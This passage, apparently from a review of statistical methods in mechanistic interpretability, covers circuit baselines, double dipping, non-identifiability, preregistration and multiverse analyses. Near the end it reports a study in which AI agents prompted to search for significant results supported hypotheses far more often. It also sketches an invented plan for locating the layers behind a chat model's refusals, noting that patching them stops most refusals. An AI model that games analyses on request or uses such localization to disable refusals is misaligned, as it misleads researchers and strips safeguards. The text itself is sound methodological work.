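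The third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. For a direction of length 1, that allows a learned component of up to 0.6. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. Even so, these benchmarks hardly separate SAEs that were free to learn their features from SAEs that weren't, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the features are the model's own.

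### Better than random, but not unique

Researchers who claim that a set of attention heads matters often compare it with random sets of the same size. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an unusually complete comparison. The researchers identified a circuit of six heads in a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce in an accelerator. With all other heads switched off, the circuit had an AUC of 0.953. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did as well or better.

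This puts the circuit at the 96th percentile. But if 4% of all six-head sets do as well, many other circuits could equally be called "the" circuit. The researchers prefer theirs because its heads have a clear interpretation, which is a reasonable basis for choosing it but is separate from its score. They also show why the full distribution is worth reporting. The random sets averaged 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125, so a test that assumed a normal distribution would have put the circuit at only about the 75th percentile.

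A circuit can outperform random sets without being specific to its task, as Li and Subramani's component circuits illustrate. Researchers could catch this problem by comparing the circuit with the circuits for other tasks, but not by drawing more random sets.

### Using the same prompts twice

A set of heads can also beat random sets because the researcher chose it using the same prompts used to test it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics, calls using the same data to choose a question and to answer it "double dipping".

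Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a behavior, and that each head's measured effect is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ten highest scores will average about 1.9, for a total of 19. If the noise is independent, the total for ten heads chosen in advance would have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so the selected set looks about six standard errors above zero. It will also easily pass a matched random check, because ten random heads will have a total near zero. On new prompts, however, the selected set's expected total is zero.

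Researchers in other fields have made the same mistake. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) gives the example of a drug that has no overall effect but seems to work in one subgroup of patients, which the researchers picked after seeing the data. Using the same data to test the effect in that subgroup exaggerates its statistical significance. According to *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026), the problem is getting worse as automated systems choose features and models with little supervision.

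As with choosing a probe's layer, the remedy is to test on separate data. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) scores candidate circuits of equal size on one set of prompts, then checks how well each reproduces the full model's answers on unseen prompts. This final test is the same whichever metric or ablation the researchers use for scoring. New prompts are easy to produce for most language tasks, so there is rarely a good reason to skip this step.

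### Repeating the whole search on relabeled data

Held-out prompts protect the final score, but a researcher may also want to know how well the search would do if there were nothing to find. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested this in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* by repeating the entire search on data with scrambled labels, a check called a selection-matched null.

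They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and asked it to choose between two words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They measured how much the model's preference changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and searched for the heads responsible. They ranked all 384 heads by estimated contribution, tested the top 192 one at a time, and kept the best 48. From these they built a set of up to 12 heads, each time adding the head that most improved the set's score. The score combined how much of the effect disappeared when they set the heads to zero and how well it returned when they gave the heads average activations from prompts with the other count.

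To build a null distribution, they paired each prompt containing 50 Bs with one containing 150, swapped the two labels with probability 1/2, and reran the whole analysis, from the first ranking to the final test. They repeated this 99 times. None of the relabeled searches did as well as the real one, so p = (1 + 0)/(99 + 1) = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 runs.

Repeating the search with randomly swapped labels rules out the possibility that the search produced the result from noise, which a comparison with random heads doesn't fully address. But the test was easy to pass. A search's final score can't exceed the count effect, which was about 3.2 in the main experiment. When labels are swapped at random in 96 pairs, the positive and negative differences mostly cancel, typically leaving an effect of about 0.3, so the relabeled searches could score only about that much. A set of heads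 that explained only half of the real effect would probably have passed too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the mechanism is unique.

Li and colleagues could run the test for only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols. In the other three, a given count always produced the same prompt, so 96 rows of data were copies of one comparison. They marked those cases as untestable instead of treating the copies as independent evidence.

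*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a similar correction for analyses by AI agents. The researcher reruns the agent with the same instructions on new versions of the dataset to estimate how likely it was to choose its original analysis. This is practical for an agent but not for a human analyst, who remembers the first dataset.

### Carrying the heads elsewhere

Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads they had chosen mattered outside the original prompts. In the new task, the model read 16 reports about an item, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. Zeroing eight heads chosen using only symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Zeroing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and zeroing eight heads chosen using the reports themselves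 lowered it by 15.2 points.

The transfer is partial and has two possible explanations. The heads may help the model weigh evidence, or they may help it output "yes" or "no", which both tasks require. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't separate these explanations. Some of their other results suggest that the answer words matter a lot. When they kept the heads fixed and measured 256 other pairs of words under each ordering, only 6% of the 1,024 cases met their standards for both removing and restoring the effect.

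Transfer to another training run of the same model needs a different standard, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. In nearly every run, these heads appeared after roughly two billion training tokens, but their positions varied much more than their timing. Other researchers can therefore expect to reproduce the finding that the model develops previous-token heads early in training, but a finding that layer 3, head 1 attends to the previous token probably describes only one network.

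### Strict tests and lenient ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned several common claims about circuits into formal tests. Three are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
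- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers had added at random.

Two other tests are more lenient. A circuit is sufficient if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size, and partially necessary if removing it usually does more damage than removing a random circuit.

They applied these tests to two circuits compiled into tiny transformers, where the correct answer is known, and to four that researchers had found in trained models. One of the four performs induction, in which a model that has seen "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" continues with "ley".

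| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Worse to remove than random edges outside the circuit | Worse to remove than random edges from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes | Yes |
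| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass | Yes | No |

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed every strict test, yet they were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This comparison is easier to win than it sounds, because a random circuit can fail by missing one vital edge. If a task needs 50 particular edges, such a random circuit will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Beating random circuits shows that the selected edges matter, but it is little evidence that they are complete or that all of them are needed. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

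Passing the strict tests should also be interpreted cautiously, because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant fault. Small samples make faults harder to detect, so a researcher with less data is more likely to see a circuit pass. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real differences. The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass, but not how often an incorrect one would.

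The results of the damage tests also depended on the type of ablation. Removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when activations were resampled from a similar prompt, but not when they were set to zero. One likely reason is that resampling every activation gives the model's normal answer to the other prompt, while resampling only the circuit leaves the model with an inconsistent mixture of activations from both prompts.

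### Two pathways that each suffice

Some disagreements between circuits remain even with perfect measurements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny model. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The output always equals X, and either part alone is enough to produce it.

If a researcher sets everything outside a proposed circuit to zero, A alone, B alone, and the two together are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B, and more data can't break it because the two circuits agree on every possible input. Researchers call this problem non-identifiable because the evidence doesn't identify a single explanation.

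A different intervention does help. Suppose the researcher forces one part to 1 while the input is 0.

| Test | Full model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts predicts every result. The ambiguity came from testing the circuits too little, and two more tests removed it. But this works because we know which interventions to try. In a large model, where backup pathways may be active only on certain prompts, researchers don't know in advance which interventions they need.

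Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted every possible explanation in networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each did the task perfectly alone. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron, and found an average of 535.8 consistent assignments, or more than 45,000 across all circuits. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps, and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

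Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. None of the tested networks had exactly one explanation. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and found only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

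These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so an explanation has very little behavior to account for. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only slightly, since adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit creates another perfect circuit. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models could behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

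The evidence from language models is mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions about how edges add up, that two circuits that share few edges can both give the right answers if their contributions to the output are close enough. If the right answer leads by 1, for example, differences of less than 0.5 in each score can't change which answer wins. The proof assumes that such a pair exists, so researchers still have to find one in a real model. The "phantom specialization" that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models is a partial example, since the circuits had different edges but nearly the same function.

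*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closer to testing uniqueness directly. The researchers took groups of neurons that seemed to explain how pretrained models answer natural-language questions, and tested every subset of each group. This is feasible for small groups because ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Non-uniqueness in real models therefore seems to be a matter of degree that researchers can measure.

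### What more prompts can settle

Circuits can differ between samples because of noise or because more than one circuit explains the behavior, and comparing a single pair of results cannot distinguish these causes. If the cause is noise, circuits from separate samples should become more alike as the samples grow. Real alternatives are harder to recognize because larger samples can also lead the method to return the same circuit each time, even though others exist.

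Suppose pathways A and B can each produce the behavior on their own, but B scores higher by 0.001 on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. A search that keeps the higher scorer will choose B about 53% of the time with 1,000 prompts and 98% of the time with a million. As the result becomes stable, the researcher may conclude that the uncertainty is gone. But A can still produce the behavior just as well, and the extra data only revealed a difference too small to matter.

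Stability across samples is therefore good evidence that the search isn't following noise, but it does little to show that the answer is unique. To look for alternatives, a researcher can repeat the search with the first circuit's parts excluded, test subsets, or force each pathway on and off as in the example. A related check, listed in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) for auditing small circuits, is whether the result changes when the search breaks ties differently. Most aspects of a sample IOI explanation passed the paper's auditing tool, but the tool flagged that nobody had explored such ties or tried several initializations.

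### Does there have to be one answer?

Some researchers think a network implements one particular algorithm and that the goal is to find it. The example with A and B supports this realist view more than it might seem to, because the network contains both pathways and the correct description includes both. A circuit that suffices to produce the behavior isn't necessarily a correct description of what the network does. But non-identifiability is also the biggest problem for realists, because they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, and faithfulness alone doesn't provide it.

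Pragmatists care only whether an explanation helps to predict or control the model. A and B are equally good for predicting behavior on ordinary inputs, but the choice between them matters for control. If a developer disables A to stop a harmful behavior, B will still produce it. Control doesn't always require a correct localization, though, since Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed at almost any layer. Pragmatic claims still need null models, because a method can look useful even when a random substitute would have done just as well.

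A third response, that these are the problems of a young field and better methods will fix them, is partly right. Better methods have already fixed some of them, as when Delisle and Tan made the most important SAE features far more reproducible. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements, such as limits on a probe's capacity and comparisons with random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers adopted one at a time. And breaking the tie between A and B requires a new kind of intervention, because scoring them more accurately would only confirm that they tie.

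A more basic objection is that researchers must choose their variables before they can use statistics, and that this choice is subjective. To claim that a head causes truthfulness, a researcher must first define "truthful". It could mean avoiding common misconceptions or reporting what the model itself represents as true, and different heads might matter for each. Breaking the model into heads, neurons or features is a similar choice. A p-value can't show that the chosen definition of "truthful" matches what people mean by the word.

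The objection is correct and applies to every check in the table, because a null model tests a measurement, not the name the researcher gives it. But the objection doesn't make all localizations equally arbitrary. Once a researcher has fixed the behavior, the permitted explanations and the measure of fit, whether a given circuit fits best is a factual question that others can check. They can also check the choice of variable, though less formally, for example by reading a hundred of the prompts labeled "truthful" and seeing whether they agree with the label.

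## Preregistration and reporting standards for localization studies

Researchers choose their robustness checks as well as their methods. If a circuit performs worse than random circuits, a researcher can try another ablation, another null model or a smaller circuit until a comparison favors the circuit, and then report only that comparison. Preregistration limits this by having researchers record their hypotheses, analysis choices and thresholds for success before they see the results.

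### What preregistration does

A researcher who preregisters a study chooses the analysis before seeing the data, so the choices can't depend on the data and a p-value has its usual meaning. In Gelman and Loken's notation, where y is the data and φ is the analyst's choices, the test is T(y; φ) instead of T(y; φ(y)). Preregistration also lets readers tell a prediction from an explanation that the researcher thought of afterwards.

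In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, as long as they follow the plan. This addresses a problem that ordinary preregistration doesn't, which is that researchers can leave a study unpublished if the results are disappointing.

Medicine adopted registration first, and psychology followed after large replication projects failed to reproduce many published results. In one project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting could explain this difference, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful or study different questions.

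AI research has mostly gone without preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI venues don't require it, and that workshops on it at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 were small initiatives.

Preregistering a choice of method doesn't make it correct. If a researcher preregisters and runs only zero ablation, readers still won't know what result mean ablation would have given.

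### When the data is a model anyone can rerun

Preregistration in psychology is credible partly because recruiting participants takes time and leaves records. GPT-2 small, by contrast, has been public since 2019, and a researcher could run a whole study on it in an afternoon, keep the specification that worked, and then register it. The registry entry would look the same as one filed before the study.

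Vaccaro's paper concerns experiments in which language models replace human participants, so another run takes seconds and costs cents. To show how much freedom this gives researchers, Vaccaro tested 2,430 specifications for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. The specifications combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The results ranged from reversed anchoring to effects stronger than those typical of people. Some of that spread may be real, since the effect may differ across models and questions, but a reader who saw only one result wouldn't know that the results varied.

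Being able to rerun experiments easily also helps honest researchers, who can test the best result of a long search on fresh prompts. The test is only valid once, because a researcher who draws new prompts after every failure will eventually pass by chance.

Testing on fresh prompts from the same generator does little to guard against secret piloting. Someone who has already run 10,000 IOI sentences knows almost exactly what the next 10,000 will show, so registering a prediction about them carries little risk. Predictions about new sentence templates or models trained from new seeds are riskier. A model released after the registration date is better still, because nobody outside the company that built it could have piloted on it. The prediction must then be able to carry over to another model, so it can't identify attention heads by number.

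### Four pass marks and one real test

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four pass marks for a complete explanation of a small transformer. The model has 104,448 parameters and reads strings of brackets. At each position it outputs the current token, the number of brackets still open, and whether the string has broken the rules. McCann trained five copies with different interior weights and tried to explain the first.

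| What the test compares | Pass mark | First model | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174, fail | Three pass, one fails |
| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0, pass | 0.26–0.30, all fail |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996, pass | 0.52–0.69, all fail |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation on the loss (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997, pass | Same measurement as patching |

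McCann acknowledges that the three passes on the first model are trivial. The "explanation" was the trained model itself with labels on its parts, so its weights had to match. The predicted effects came from integrated gradients, which by a mathematical identity equal the measured effects apart from small numerical errors. Only the output test could fail, and it compared the model with the correct answers, so it measured how confidently the model was right more than how good the explanation was.

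McCann's original plan was harder to pass. It called for an explanation written separately as a program and compiled with Tracr, and for predictions from attribution patching. Tracr wasn't available on McCann's system, and attribution patching's predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59 across the five models. McCann replaced both. Under the original plan, the patching test would have failed on every model. McCann reports these changes and a cut in the number of test samples, but elsewhere describes a change in how the models were trained as the project's only deviation. A plan has to specify what the researcher will compare, as well as the pass mark.

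On Pythia-70m, attribution patching badly underestimated the effect of ablating a whole layer. It predicted that the loss would rise by 0.01 to 0.37, but the true increases were between 5.1 and 6.1. Its estimates for single edges may be more accurate, because replacing one edge is a much smaller change than replacing a whole layer.

The failures on the other four models led McCann to look for what differed between them. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than predicting the average activation every time would have. After McCann rotated the second model's activations with a single matrix, the SAE did nearly as well on them as on those of the model it was trained on. The same correction worked on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. If this holds more widely, a direction that researchers find in one training run means little in another until they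 align the two runs' activations.

McCann arrived at this explanation after the tests had failed, so it is exploratory, and part of it is puzzling. The rotations between Pythia models look completely random. Yet at the middle layers, before any rotation, at least 99% of SAE features had a counterpart in another model with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Randomly rotated directions in 512 dimensions would rarely reach 0.2. This could be because the SAEs started from the same random weights and changed little during training, but McCann doesn't test this.

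McCann calls the pass thresholds "pre-registered" and cites an earlier position piece, but gives no registry entry, link or time stamp, so readers have to trust that McCann set them before seeing the results. The fixed thresholds were still useful because, as in Plascencia's preregistered SAE study, they kept a near miss from being counted as a pass. McCann reported a result 1.74 times the threshold without changing the threshold.

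### What each proposal would constrain

Four recent proposals would limit analysts' choices at different points.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Choices it constrains | Choices it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability bar | Show that circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples have a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 | The size and variety of the prompt set, indirectly | Metric, ablation, unit and circuit size |
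| Reporting workflow | State the task, remaining error, uncertainty, alternatives, null models and scope | Which of these a paper can leave out | The task itself, and when to settle on it |
| Continuous review | Post critiques, replications and negative results, and turn them into guidelines | Choices that others later dispute | Everything before publication |
| Template for AI-agent experiments | Register models, prompts, settings, pilots, tests and exclusions | Most choices made after registration | Which options to register |

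Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest the stability threshold, and a circuit that misses it can still be published with a caveat. A bad circuit can easily pass. A search that always returns the same single edge scores 1, and two random selections that each keep 89% of a model's edges have an expected index of 0.89/(2 − 0.89), or about 0.80. The index therefore needs to be reported with the circuit's size and faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to justify their settings and show how the circuit changes under others. This advice covers many more choices than the stability threshold does, but it has no numerical threshold of its own.

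*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a workflow in which researchers first define the task. They state which behavior and inputs they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they allow, which questions the explanation must answer (such as what happens when a given head is off), and how they score the answers. They then report how much error the best explanation leaves, whether others fit equally well, how much the result varies, and which null models it beat. The paper concedes that researchers can still choose a task that favors the explanation they like, and it relies on readers to notice this once the task is stated. Preregistration would strengthen the workflow, because without a dated record readers can't tell whether researchers chose the task before they saw the results.

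*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. The paper proposes a public platform where anyone can add a replication, a negative result or a criticism at any time. Experts would turn recurring advice into guidelines, such as testing activation patching on several sets of prompts. An auditing system would track which experiments support each claim. The guidelines would be "guides, not doctrines", so that nobody mistakes a completed checklist for proof. This approach can catch choices that nobody thought to register, but only after publication and only if enough researchers take part.

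Vaccaro's template constrains researchers the most. They register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. If they plan to test several prompts or models, they list and report all of them. They can adapt the design to early results if the plan includes the rule for doing so, for example "if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, add 500 tokens of context". They also describe their pilot work and attest that data collection hasn't begun. Since the template is for behavioral experiments, a localization researcher would need to add the unit, the ablation, the circuit's cut-off and the null model.

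### Surprises, secret pilots and arbitrary bars

A common worry is that fixed plans discourage the unplanned exploration that produces many discoveries. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory, and the dead-salmons paper exempts exploratory work from its requirements. McCann's rotation finding suggests that failing a fixed test can also produce surprises. But if reviewers treat exploratory work as weak, researchers will have a reason to present exploratory results as predicted.

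Secret piloting is harder to address. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template report how many prompts and models they tried before registering, and Vaccaro argues that a written record makes lying riskier. This should help with researchers who forget to mention their pilots. It does less to stop those who lie, because someone with a downloaded model can produce clean-looking raw outputs at any time. It is safer to have another group run the registered test, or to run it on a model that didn't exist at registration.

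Pass marks are also somewhat arbitrary. An index of 0.79 is practically the same as 0.81, and nobody has shown that 0.8 separates good circuits from bad ones. Reporting the index as well as the pass or fail verdict deals with the first problem. To test the 0.8 threshold, researchers could run their method on compiled models with known circuits and see what index the correct circuits get. Choosing a single specification is arbitrary in the same way, and Vaccaro suggests registering a set of specifications together with a rule for combining them.

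Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration increased stress and lengthened projects, but recommended it overall. The extra computing is often small. Scores for all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts come to about 32 million numbers, or 130 megabytes, and each bootstrap sample only averages them again. According to the dead-salmons paper, several null models need no more than one extra run of the network. A search such as ACDC takes more computing, because the researcher has to repeat it for every sample.

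Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, economists who wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Many machine learning researchers consider shared code enough protection because anyone can rerun the study, but rerunning the code reproduces only the analysis the researchers reported. To find the analyses they abandoned, reviewers would have to try alternatives, and few have time to do so.

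### When specifications answer different questions

Registering a multiverse avoids having to pick a single specification, but it can mislead if the specifications have different estimands, meaning the exact quantities they are meant to estimate. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that such a multiverse fails as a way to answer a research question. For example, if half of the specifications are meant to identify the heads that carry the name "Mary" and half the heads that signal that a name comes next, a wide spread of results doesn't measure uncertainty about either question.

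In one project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams disagreed, but a later reanalysis found much less variation among the analyses that plausibly had the same estimand. Some of the variation in Mahale's IOI multiverse may likewise arise because its metrics measure different quantities.

Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers treat the most common result in a multiverse as the most likely one. Suppose an attention head matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. An analyst who includes zero ablation and three slightly different versions of mean ablation will report that the head doesn't matter in 75% of specifications, but that figure comes from counting mean ablation three times.

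A multiverse with mixed estimands can still serve as criticism. If researchers in a field switch between metrics without comment, running all of the metrics shows what a paper could have reported. For drawing conclusions, it is better to run a separate multiverse for each question. The results are then longer and harder to read, and researchers must also choose which specifications belong together. Rohrer and colleagues point out that, without preregistration, researchers could choose the grouping that supports their result.

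### Thousands of AI analysts

AI agents can now carry out whole analyses, so searching through specifications takes little human labor as well as little computing. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and let them make every other choice. They used three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a survey on television news and political views. Four language models did the work under five sets of instructions. The researchers gave one group of agents neutral instructions, told a second that the hypothesis was plausible, and told a third that it was implausible. They told a fourth to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, and openly encouraged a fifth to search for a significant result.

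Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed a validity check by another AI agent. Agents instructed to search supported the hypothesis more often than those told it was implausible, by 34 percentage points on the survey data and 66 on the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, so the instruction to search accounted for most of these gaps.

The check rejected 57% of runs with the strongest instructions and 23% of neutral ones. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, so the auditor may share blind spots with that analyst. None of the tasks was a localization study, but localization involves at least as many open choices.

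Bertran and colleagues want researchers who use AI analysts to publish their exact prompts and the spread of results. Prompts alone are not enough, because even a neutral prompt gives different answers on different runs, and a researcher could run it 50 times and report only one. A full log of the runs would reveal this selective reporting.

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, argue that agents have moved the bottleneck from producing analyses to organizing and checking them. Their software uses language models to extract the decisions from each analysis's code and compare them with its write-up, which exposes "silent decisions" that appear only in the code. They avoid a fixed list of categories because such lists miss decisions. They report that in Bertran and colleagues' study, about a third of 1,120 recovered items fell outside the list. A registration form with fixed fields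 will have the same problem, which is a good reason to register runnable code along with the form.

Researchers can also use agents to measure how much a written plan leaves open. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one human team's documented method from the soccer project and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the choices the team hadn't written down made little difference in that case.

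### A one-page plan for a claim about refusal

The model, the pilot and all the numbers in the plan below are invented for illustration. After some exploring, a researcher suspects that a 32-layer chat model's refusals depend on layers 10 to 14.

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | Refusal of harmful requests depends on layers 10–14 more than on any separate block of five layers |
| Pilot | 200 pairs of requests; the researcher tried blocks of three, five and seven layers |
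| Behavior | Starting a reply with one of 12 listed refusal phrases |
| Prompts | 1,000 pairs of requests with equal numbers of tokens, one harmful and one harmless; no exclusions |
| Metric | Log-odds of a refusal phrase, ln(p/(1 − p)) |
| Unit | Everything the heads and MLPs in five adjacent layers add to the residual stream |
| Ablations | Values from the paired harmless request; averages over 500 other harmless requests, position by position |
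| Aggregation rule | Average over pairs, then divide |
| Cut-off | None left to choose, because the range stays at 10–14 |
| Null model | The same test on 1,000 pairs of harmless yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, scored by the log-odds of "yes" |
| Pass mark | With both ablations, a share removed of at least 0.5, and at least 0.2 more than every separate block and the null model |
| Held-out test | The 1,000 pairs come from writers who haven't seen the pilot, after registration, and cover new types of harm; one run only |
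| Failure | Missing any part of the pass mark; no verdict if harmful and harmless requests differ by less than 4 in log-odds |

The share removed is

(harmful − patched) / (harmful − harmless)

where each term is an average log-odds. Suppose it is 3 for harmful requests, −5 for harmless ones, and −2 for harmful requests with layers 10–14 patched. The share removed is 5/8, or about 0.63. In terms of probability, log-odds of 3 and −2 correspond to 95% and 12%, so the patch would stop most refusals.

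The plan includes a null model because layers 10–14 might carry the content of any request. If patching them also reverses the answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions, the effect isn't specific to refusal. The plan leaves out zero ablation because it would also remove whatever these layers do for every prompt.

Suppose layers 10–14 score 0.63 with the first ablation and layers 15–19 score 0.48. The lead is 0.15, so the claim fails. The researcher can still report that layers 10–14 had the largest effect of the blocks tested. If layers 12–16 turn out to score higher, a claim about them is a new hypothesis and needs its own registration and new prompts.

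Passing this test wouldn't show that these layers are the only ones able to produce a refusal, since others might take over if a developer permanently disabled these. The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2 are judgment calls, and a developer who only wanted a place to put a monitor could reasonably set them lower.

Before registering, the researcher could give the plan and the pilot data to ten AI agents and check whether they all calculate the same share. If they don't, the plan is missing a detail, such as the system prompt or how to treat a reply that begins with a refusal but then answers the question.
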